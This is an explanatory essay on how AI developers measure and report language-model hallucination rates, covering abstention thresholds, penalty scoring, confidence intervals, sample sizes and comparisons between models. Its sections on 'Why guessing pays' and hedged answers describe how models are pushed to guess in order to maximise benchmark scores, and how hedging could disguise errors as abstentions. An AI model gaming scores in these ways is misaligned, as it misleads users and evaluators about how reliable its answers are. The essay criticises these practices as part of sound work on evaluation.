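Two models with the same knowledge can have very different error rates on the same questions if one guesses when it is unsure and the other abstains. Setting the threshold of a diagnostic test involves a similar choice. In *Identifying COVID-19 cases in outpatient settings*, a statistical model for detecting infected patients caught 88% of severe cases when its threshold was set for a specificity of at least 95%. Lowering the minimum specificity to 90% raised this to 98%, but doubled the permitted number of false alarms from 5 to 10 for every 100 people without the disease.

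The better threshold depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm. Readers therefore need to know which threshold the researchers used and whether they fixed it in advance, a detail STARD also calls for.

### One model, three error rates

For a language model, the threshold is how confident it has to be before it answers. Developers rarely set this as a number, since it comes out of the model's training and instructions, but it affects the error rate in the same way. Suppose a developer could adjust it, and tested one model on 1,000 questions at three settings:

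| Share answered | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| 80% | 736 | 64 | 200 | 8% |
| 50% | 490 | 10 | 500 | 2% |

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of questions answered. The developer could truthfully publish any of the three error rates for this model. Going from 20% to 2% would look like a tenfold improvement, but the model would only be abstaining more often, and it would give 310 fewer right answers.

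As the model answers more questions, the answers it adds are less often right. Going from the 50% setting to the 80% setting adds 300 answers, of which 246 (82%) are right. Going from 80% to 100% adds another 200, of which only 64 (32%) are right. A pharmacist wouldn't want those last 200 answers, though somebody looking for ideas to check might.

If the model abstained at random, its error rate would stay at about 20% however few questions it answered. The faster the rate falls as the model abstains more, the better the model is at abstaining on questions it would get wrong. A fair comparison of two models therefore requires either their error rates at the same share of questions answered or both models' curves. If one model answers 60% of questions with a 5% error rate and another answers 80% with an 8% error rate, those figures alone don't show which is better.

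### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests push models towards answering every question. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. Under simplified assumptions, the paper proves a lower limit on the error rate of a model that has just finished pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

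Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues think benchmark scoring discourages this. A right answer usually gets one point, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both get zero. A random guess at a birthday therefore has a better expected score than abstaining, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score an "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

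Their remedy, which some school exams have long used, is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering raises the model's expected score only if its confidence, $p$, is greater than the threshold, $t$. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) With the 3-point penalty, a model with 80% confidence gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with 70% confidence loses 0.2.

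Applied to the invented model above, the penalty changes which setting scores best:

| Share answered | No penalty | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 600 | 200 | −1,000 |
| 80% | 736 | 672 | 544 | 160 |
| 50% | 490 | 480 | 460 | 400 |

Answering everything wins only when wrong answers cost nothing, which is how most benchmarks work.

Kalai and colleagues also want the test's instructions to state the penalty, so that the model can adjust to it. This would give developers, who can't set a threshold inside the model, a practical way to draw the curve. They can run the same test with several stated thresholds and record how many questions the model answers, and how many it gets wrong, at each one.

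### Why three outcomes are needed

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put o4-mini two points ahead of the newer model, even though o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Both models were unreliable when they did answer these questions, since about 54% of the newer model's answers and 76% of o4-mini's were wrong.

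These figures alone don't show whether the newer model knows less than o4-mini or just guesses less. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, reports that the newer model became the more accurate of the two once the instructions explained the scoring. Its lower accuracy in the original comparison therefore came from guessing less.

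Anthropic moved in the opposite direction with Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows. Artificial Analysis found the same pattern in Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the versions on general release. Applying different penalties to its figures shows how much the verdict depends on the scoring:

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
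| Right | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Wrong | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Abstained or partially correct | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −0.6 | −4.2 |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the shares of right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points. Fable 5.1 is better by accuracy and worse by its share of wrong answers, and the two models tie when a wrong answer cancels out a right one. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, Fable 5 does better, though both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The differences are small, but a developer that published only one of these measures could present the same results as progress, decline or no change.

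If the developer publishes all three outcomes, readers can apply whatever penalty suits them. A programmer who will know within seconds if a suggestion doesn't work could set it near zero, while a solicitor checking a filing deadline might choose nine points or more.

### Testing the remedy

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores really do discourage developers from reducing hallucinations. They used a simple method of making a model more careful. The model answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. The paper gives each model's accuracy and its net score, and subtracting one from the other gives the share of wrong answers:

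| Model | Right: before, after | Wrong: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The method cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two-thirds but also lowered its accuracy by seven points. Many users would accept that trade, but a team that judged changes by accuracy would have rejected the method for all four models.

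When the instructions stated the scoring, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence because Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure there. When the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining, so the gain of one or two points came from a second attempt at the question rather than from abstaining.

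Stating the penalty also helped without the double-checking. When the instructions included the rule that a wrong answer would cancel out a right one, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking. A 3-point penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, yet fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave at that penalty were right.

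So the models were poorly calibrated. A calibrated model is right 75% of the time when it is 75% confident. The penalty rule works as intended only if the model's confidence is roughly correct. Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025 that models are often well calibrated after pretraining but can lose that calibration in later training. A developer that reports that its model answers when it is 90% sure therefore also has to count how many of those answers are right.

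### Objections

The 2026 paper concedes that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model might learn to abstain when its instructions mention a penalty but keep guessing in ordinary conversations. Results with stated penalties can show that a model is able to abstain, but a developer would still need to test whether it does so on ordinary prompts.

Answers also don't always fit into three categories. "I would guess 1987, but check" falls between a plain answer and an abstention. If a developer counted every such response as an abstention, it could lower its error rate by training the model to hedge, even though users would still read the wrong date. Developers should publish their rule for classifying hedged answers. The safest rule is probably to grade every answer that gives a specific date or figure, hedged or not, as right or wrong, and to report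 separately how often the model hedged.

Benchmarks may also be less to blame than Kalai and colleagues suggest. They show by simple arithmetic that guessing scores better than abstaining under the usual scoring, but not how much of the guessing in real models results from that scoring. In OpenAI's own example, the company released a model that abstained on 52% of SimpleQA's questions and scored below its predecessor on accuracy, so a developer that wants a more cautious model can train one without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

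Developers can also change how they report their own results. A year later, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra still gave one percentage per model for GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, without showing how often each model abstained. Versions of both tests were among the nine that Kalai and colleagues had found gave no credit for abstaining.

A test of abstention is one-sided if it includes only questions that a model should decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names, with the option of answering "NA" if they didn't know the species. The models described the invented microbes anyway in about a third of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 92%. A model that answered "NA" to everything would have had a perfect score on these questions. A low rate of describing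 invented microbes is therefore informative only alongside the share of real species on which the same model answers "NA", just as a diagnostic test's specificity means little without its sensitivity.

The lowest rate was gpt-5-nano's, at 0.5%, which was better than the much larger GPT-5's 2.5%. OpenAI had suggested one way this can happen. A small model with no ability in Māori can abstain from a question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A larger model may therefore need to estimate its own reliability more accurately just to match a small one on this kind of test.

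### Choosing the best effort setting afterwards

An effort setting differs somewhat from a threshold, because more reasoning can improve the whole curve by helping a model get more questions right, whereas a stricter threshold only moves the model along the curve. But both change the error rate, and a developer can try several settings and publish the best result, as OpenAI did with the "maximum at any effort" scores in its launch table.

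Medical researchers have studied the same problem with thresholds. In 2008 Leeflang, Moons and colleagues warned in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* that choosing a threshold from the data can make a test look more accurate than it is. The threshold that does best in a sample is likely to have done so partly by chance.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured the size of the effect with real patients. Doctors traditionally treat a score of 10 or more on the questionnaire as a sign of possible depression. The researchers combined 100 studies with 44,503 participants, treated them as a complete population, and drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes. In each sample, they picked the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.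 This overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 people per sample, 2.2 points with 500 and 1.8 points with 1,000. Specificity stayed within one point of its true value, probably because nine in ten participants did not have depression, so it was calculated from far more people.

Real studies of depression questionnaires are often small enough for this to matter. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 such studies, in which the median study had 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. The COVID-19 researchers also saw specificity fall by 6% to 9% when they applied their chosen thresholds to new patients, though differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of the drop.

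The same thing can happen with a language model's error rate. Suppose a model has five effort settings and its true error rate is 4.2% at all of them. The developer tests each setting on a separate set of 500 questions. It should find about 21 errors per setting, but the counts will vary by chance, and the lowest of the five will average about 16 errors, or 3.2%. If the developer publishes that lowest rate, it will understate the true rate by about a quarter on average. If it tested the same setting again on new questions, the rate would average 4.2%.

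Reporting the older model's lowest result as well doesn't remove the problem. If its true error rate were 12.2% at all five settings, its lowest result would average about 10.5%. The older model would then appear to make 3.3 times as many errors as the new one, when the true ratio is 2.9. The comparison would be even less fair if the older model had fewer settings and so fewer chances of a lucky result.

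The 4.2% and 12.2% are the rates in OpenAI's launch table, but the rest of the example is invented, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's figures are too low. The effect shrinks as the test grows, and with 5,000 questions per setting, the lowest result would average about 3.9%. It would also be smaller if every setting were tested on the same questions, as is likely, because an unusually easy set would then lower the error rate for all of them. Readers can't estimate the effect for OpenAI's benchmark without knowing how many questions it contains and how many settings the company tried.

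Error rates probably differ between settings, and the lowest one may be a real achievement, but it applies only to people who use that setting. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 at "max effort", which differs from OpenAI's practice, although the two sound similar. A tester who decides in advance to use the highest setting can't pick a setting because its score happened to be good, and readers know which setting the score belongs to.

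A developer that wants to advertise its best setting could find that setting with one set of questions and then measure its error rate on another. It would be simpler to publish the results for every setting, broken down into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, since the developer has already run the tests. If the launch post has room for only one rate per model, it should give the rate at the default setting, because many users never change it.

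## How uncertain the rate is

If a developer retested the same model at the same setting with new questions of the same kind, it would get a slightly different error rate. The size of the difference depends mostly on the number of questions. OpenAI reports 4.2% for Astra on its internal hallucination benchmark but doesn't say how many questions it used. If Astra made 21 errors in 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8% to 6.3%. If it made 210 errors in 5,000, the interval runs from 3.7% to 4.8%. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so ten times as many questions make it only about a third as wide.

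STARD covers both confidence intervals and the choice of sample size. In language model evaluation, the usual starting point is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, who works at Anthropic, treated a test as an experiment on a sample of questions and gave formulas for the uncertainty in the result. A few earlier publications, such as the Llama 3 technical report, had included intervals, but Miller calculated that some of the Llama 3 intervals were probably too narrow and others too wide.

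### What a 95% interval means

The 95% describes the method. If a developer tested many fresh sets of questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. Any single interval either contains it or doesn't. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) discusses the common mistake of thinking that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside a particular 95% confidence interval. An interval with that property is a credible interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics and requires an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. With thousands of questions, the two kinds of interval usually have nearly the same endpoints.

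The interval is for the average error rate on questions like those in the test, so a lawyer who asks only hard questions can easily see a rate outside it. If a system card contains 40 intervals at the 95% level, about two should exclude the true rate. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) warns auditors that computing a separate interval for each comparison doesn't guarantee that all the conclusions hold at once.

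### Why rare errors need a different formula

The usual textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. If $\hat{p}$ is the measured error rate and $n$ the number of questions, it is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

This interval works for large tests with error rates that aren't close to 0% or 100%. But when the model makes no errors, $\hat{p}$ is zero and so is the width of the interval, as though the developer had proved that the model never fails.

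Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. The textbook formula estimates the spread from the measured rate. Wilson instead considered each possible true rate, worked out the spread that it would produce, and kept the rates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. With $z = 1.96$, the result is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

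| Errors | Questions | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | 50 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 21 | 500 | 2.4% to 6.0% | 2.8% to 6.3% |
| 210 | 5,000 | 3.6% to 4.8% | 3.7% to 4.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues compared several methods on 80,000 simulated tests with between 3 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over simulated models whose true scores were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the method does much worse when errors are rare. A model with a true error rate of 1% will answer 100 questions without a mistake 37% of the time, and the textbook interval is then 0% to 0%. The textbook interval therefore contains this model's true rate in only about 63% of 100-question tests, compared with about 92% for Wilson's.

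Either Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one is recommended for showing how uncertain an error rate is. A third method, called "exact", tends to give intervals wider than necessary. SciPy, a free software library, computes Wilson's interval in a line or two of code.

### When the model makes no errors

Zero is the easiest result to overread. If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through 300 independent runs without failing is $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. So a developer that sees no failures in 300 runs can't confidently rule out a true rate of 1%. In general, the highest rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time satisfies

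$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without a single case to show with 95% confidence that an agent deletes the wrong files in fewer than one run in 10,000.

Wilson's upper limit is a little higher, at 1.3% for 300 runs, because a two-sided 95% interval aims to leave only 2.5% on each side. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests the advice that language models give, includes the Wilson limit when it reports no failures. With no failures in 65 responses, the rate could still be as high as 5.6%.

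Astra had a 0.0% rate of destructive actions in OpenAI's office-software test. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 6% if OpenAI did 50 runs, or 0.06% if it did 5,000. The 0.0% might not mean zero failures, since two failures in 5,000 runs also round to 0.0%. A count such as "0 of 5,000" would show both the number of failures and the number of runs, and would take hardly any more space in the table.

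### Claims from the same response

The formulas so far assume that answers are independent, but claims within one response usually aren't. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, the career and the date of death wrong together.

Suppose a developer collects 500 responses with eight claims each, and finds that 168 of the 4,000 claims are wrong, which is again 4.2%. Suppose also that errors within a response have a correlation of 0.2. This means that if one claim is wrong, the chance that another claim in the same response is wrong rises from 4.2% to about 23%. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance. With $m$ claims per response and a correlation of $\rho$, it is

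$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 7 \times 0.2 = 2.4$$

The 4,000 claims carry about as much information as 1,670 independent claims (4,000 / 2.4), so the interval widens from 3.6%–4.9% to 3.3%–5.3%. If the claims in each response were either all right or all wrong, the 4,000 claims would carry only as much information as 500 independent ones.

A developer that has the marked answers doesn't need to guess the correlation, because Miller's formula for a clustered standard error accounts for it using those answers. On results from real Anthropic models, the adjustment made a large difference for some tests and very little for others. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so those questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.9 for MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten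 languages, and only 1.1 for RACE-H, another reading test. Readers can't guess how much the adjustment matters for a given test, so Miller suggests publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

Repeated attempts on one scenario form a cluster too. The 4,100 investigations in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 covered only about 2,100 scenarios, so they provide less information than 4,100 separate scenarios would. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered formula can give intervals that miss the true rate too often in small tests, where they prefer a Bayesian method. For hallucination, a developer can avoid most of the clustering problem by also reporting the share of responses with at least one error, since each response then counts once.

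### Questions, model and grader

An error rate can change between two tests of the same model for three reasons: the developer asks different questions, the model answers the same question differently, or the grader marks the same answer differently. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only some of this variation. If a developer asks $n$ questions $K$ times each, then, leaving the grader aside,

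$$\text{variance of the rate} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between questions} + \frac{\text{average variance within a question}}{K}\right)$$

Suppose the developer asks 500 questions ten times each and gets 210 wrong answers out of 5,000. If the model failed every time on the same 21 questions, the repeats add no information, and the interval is still 2.8% to 6.3%. If every question has the same 4.2% chance of going wrong, each repeat adds as much information as a new question, and the interval narrows to 3.7% to 4.8%. Most tests fall between these cases, but readers can't tell where if the developer publishes only "5,000 answers".

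*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a study of 22 models by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two tasks on which models averaged about 83%. One task was reading tables, and the other was judging whether arguments were valid. Models were less consistent on the logic task when they met the same question again, while their performance on the table task differed more from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the logic score more than in the table score.

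Miller advises against trying to remove the model's randomness by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At zero temperature, the model may always get right a true-or-false question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. In his worked example, this triples the variance between questions, which asking each question more times can't reduce. Some randomness also remains at zero temperature, because the way a provider batches requests can still change the output.

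Language models are also inconsistent graders. In *MERCI Cards* (2026), a language model marked each of 18 reports 15 times. Averaging the 15 marks removes much of the grader's inconsistency, but the sample is still only 18 reports. Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes the grader makes every time, which require the correction for sensitivity and specificity.

*Watson & Holmes* (2026), which presents a benchmark comparing models with people, shows how much uncertainty a small sample of questions can add. The benchmark has 37 questions, and only five people took the test. The best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the 95% interval extended down to the 86th. The choice of questions and the choice of people each contributed more uncertainty than the model's variation between runs.

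The developer's claim determines which of these sources belong in the interval. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so their selection adds no uncertainty and the interval is narrower. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Users don't ask the benchmark's questions, so they need an error rate based on generalized accuracy, with its wider interval.

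### How many questions are enough

A test can also be too small to detect a real improvement. Suppose an old model's true error rate is 4% and a new one's is 2%. The number of questions each model needs for the test to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (80% "power", at the 5% level) is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

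With 500 questions per model, the chance is only about 46%, so the developer would be more likely than not to miss a halving of the error rate. Each further halving is harder to detect:

| Old rate | New rate | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

These figures assume that each model answers its own random set of questions. Developers normally give both models the same set, and an analysis that uses this pairing often needs fewer questions. Miller assumes pairing in his example, where a test needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. That is sensible for accuracy scores in the middle of the range, but two models with error rates below 3% can't differ by 3 points.

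The same formula gives a rough idea of which published differences could be chance. Detecting a fall from 12.2% to 4.2%, the rates in OpenAI's launch table for Sol and Astra, takes only about 180 questions per model, so even a fairly small benchmark could have shown a real improvement. Detecting the rise from GPT-5's 7.3% of responses with a major error to GPT-5.1's 8.8% takes about 5,200 per model. Aigazine's summary mentions only "thousands" of prompts, so the apparent increase in errors may have been real or just noise.

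Large tests can be expensive when experts have to mark the answers. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $2 million for labelling the 510 contracts in one legal dataset. A developer that can't afford thousands of such items can still run a small test if it publishes the interval and doesn't announce an improvement that the test was too small to detect. If it can afford more runs but not more questions, repeating each question helps somewhat. In another of Miller's examples, asking each of 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

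### How often evaluators report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers papers through 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) gives a more recent count for one narrow field, where 12 of 27 papers reported neither intervals nor significance tests for their main results. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for system cards. Of the eight measurements by OpenAI and Anthropic compared earlier, one had a stated 95% interval and one had error bars.

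Error bars can mislead readers if the developer doesn't say what they show. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo found that most error bars in recent charts from AI companies showed one standard error in each direction. Such a bar is about half as wide as a 95% interval and captures the true value only about 68% of the time, so two models can look clearly different when their 95% intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals don't prove that there is no difference, though. Arawjo also quotes Anthropic's label on some recent results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". The label gives no confidence level, and it suggests that Anthropic resampled the model's attempts and held the questions fixed. If so, the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

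In January 2026 NIST, a US government agency, released draft guidance on benchmark testing, AI 800-2, for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and its adoption as voluntary. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying results beyond what a benchmark was built to measure. In February NIST released AI 800-3, the statistical report with the two kinds of accuracy.

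Developers that want to publish intervals have plenty of guidance. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft with advice for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends choosing the number of questions with a power calculation, running several trials per question and reporting an interval or standard error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists statistical information on uncertainty among the minimum disclosures.

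### Narrow intervals around the wrong number

As Reitsma and colleagues warn, an interval describes random error and not bias, so it may give readers false confidence when the developer has chosen its questions badly. A larger test can make this worse. Suppose a model's error rate in ordinary use is 6%, but the developer's questions are easier than its users' and the model gets only 4.2% of them wrong. With 500 questions, the interval of 2.8% to 6.3% happens to include the true rate. With 5,000, the interval's upper limit is 4.8%, and a careful reader would wrongly rule out 6%.

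Miller's formulas treat a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a larger, imaginary collection. But Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data were easy to get. For most benchmarks, then, nobody knows how well the imaginary collection matches what users ask.

Leaving out the interval wouldn't remove the bias, and someone who reads a bare "4.2%" can't tell whether the developer asked 50 questions or 50,000. Developers would do better to include the interval, state what it covers, such as "95% interval for questions drawn like these, sampling error only", and describe how they drew the questions.

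The objection is more useful as advice on where to spend money. With 5,000 questions, the margin of error is already below 0.6 percentage points, while misjudging the grader's specificity by one point can move the corrected rate by more than a point. Paying for more questions of the same kind would therefore add little. In the example above, the developer would learn more from a random sample of 500 real requests. If the model got 30 of them wrong, the interval would run from about 4% to 8%, which is wide but contains the true rate.

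## What the rate is compared with

Developers rarely publish an error rate on its own. They put it next to the rate of an older model or a rival's model, or they publish only the difference. OpenAI published only the difference when it announced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims for GPT-5.5 Instant, and two very different pairs of rates would fit that figure:

| Old rate | New rate | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Wrong claims left per 100,000 |
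|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 10.5 points | 9,500 |
| 0.2% | 0.095% | 52.5% | 0.105 points | 95 |

If the new rate is 9.5%, a doctor who reads a summary containing ten claims should expect about one of them to be wrong. If it is 0.095%, the doctor would read about 100 such summaries for each wrong claim.

### Relative and absolute reductions

Medical researchers have a rule for this in CONSORT, a checklist like STARD but for randomised trials of treatments. Under item 26, which appears in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, researchers should report yes-or-no outcomes such as death in both absolute and relative terms.

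*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the earlier CONSORT checklist, explains why trials need to report both relative and absolute effects. Relative effects tend to be more stable than absolute ones when the starting risk changes, so they carry over better to other patients. But a relative effect alone can make a treatment for a rare problem look more important than it is. Both points apply to language models. If GPT-5.5 Instant cuts wrong claims by 52.5% on most kinds of question, a hospital can estimate its new error rate by multiplying its rate with the old model by 0.475, but it can't estimate the remaining risk without knowing that old rate.

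People also respond more strongly to relative figures. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* reviewed 35 studies that presented the same risks in different ways. When a reduction was given in relative terms, people perceived it as larger, by 0.41 standard deviations on average, and found it more persuasive, by 0.66. Health professionals were as susceptible as the public. None of the studies measured what people did afterwards, so the effect on real decisions is uncertain.

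One experiment with general practitioners found a much bigger gap. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 68% of 132 doctors said yes to a drug that would halve their risk of dying from heart disease over ten years. Only 18% of another 136 said yes when the drug would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same benefit. The second wording replaced a relative figure with an absolute one, but it also replaced the chance of dying with the chance of not dying, so the relative figure may account for only part of the gap. Developers can make the same two changes. "Half as many errors" and "accuracy up from 98% to 99%" can describe the same model, and a company could use the first kind of wording for its improvements and the second kind for its regressions.

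Cochrane also objects that relative figures alone don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms. Suppose a new model has an error rate of 0.1% instead of 0.2% but abstains on 8% of questions instead of 5%. Per 1,000 questions, users get one fewer wrong answer and 30 more abstentions. Some would accept that trade, but they need the absolute figures to decide, because "50% fewer errors" sounds well worth a few more abstentions.

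Trial researchers often break their own rule of reporting both absolute and relative measures. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, earlier reviews found that only 8% to 20% of published trials reported both. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* argues that the event rate in each group plus either measure could be enough. AI developers could do something even simpler and publish both models' error rates, from which readers can calculate both measures. OpenAI did this in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra, where the error rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, a reduction of 8 percentage points, or 66%. The company that calculated the 52.5% figure must have had both rates, so publishing them would have taken little extra work.

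### Asking both models the same questions

Two models can have different error rates because one faced harder questions. *Meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies in mental health* distinguishes direct comparisons, in which the same study evaluates both tests, from indirect ones, which also draw on studies of only one test. Differences between the studies and between their patients can distort an indirect comparison. Comparing a hallucination rate from OpenAI's system card with one from Anthropic's is an indirect comparison, and probably a poor one, because the questions, definitions and graders all differ.

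The best way to compare two tests is to give both to the same patients and check the results against the same reference standard. Medical researchers often can't do this. *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions* counted 52 Cochrane reviews that compared tests, and only 22 included more than three studies with a direct comparison. It also warns that patients who needed more than one test may be unusual. AI developers don't face these obstacles, because they can put every question to both models for the cost of the computing and the marking.

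Suppose an old model and a new one answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | New model wrong | New model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Old model right | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't help show which is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, therefore uses only the 40 questions on which the models differ. If the models were equally accurate, those 40 should split roughly evenly, but here the old model made 30 of the errors and the new one 10:

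$$\frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10} = 10$$

Equally accurate models would produce a statistic at least this large only about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). If the developer treated the paired results as two separate samples, it would get p ≈ 0.04, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The estimated improvement is 2 percentage points in both analyses, but pairing narrows the 95% confidence interval from 0.1–3.9 points to 0.8–3.2 points. A developer would need about 780 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, compared with about 1,860 per model if each model answered different questions.

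Pairing helps because the models share errors, since both tend to get hard questions wrong. If they had shared only two errors, about as many as expected if their mistakes were unrelated, pairing would barely help and the p value would again be about 0.04. If all 40 of the new model's errors had been among the old model's 60, the p value would be about 0.00001. The error rates are 6% and 4% in all three cases, so readers can't calculate the paired p value unless the developer publishes the four counts.

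Those counts also show the ten questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A company that has built a product on the old model may care more about those ten than about the net improvement. The new model will have missed some of them by chance, and the developer could find out which by asking it the same questions again.

### Choosing the comparator

A developer can compare its model with at least five things, and each answers a different question.

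| Comparator | Question it answers | How a developer can make its model look good |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | Is it worth upgrading? | Choose an old or fast version, or a test limit that hurts only the older model |
| A rival's model | Which model should a customer buy? | Choose a weaker rival, or run it with poor tools or instructions |
| A search engine | Is asking the model better than looking it up? | Count only the top result, or ask questions that no single page answers |
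| A professional working alone | Could the model do this work instead? | Recruit non-specialists, take away their usual tools or give them little time |
| A professional using the model | Does the model help the person? | Recruit people who check answers more carefully in a study than they do at work |

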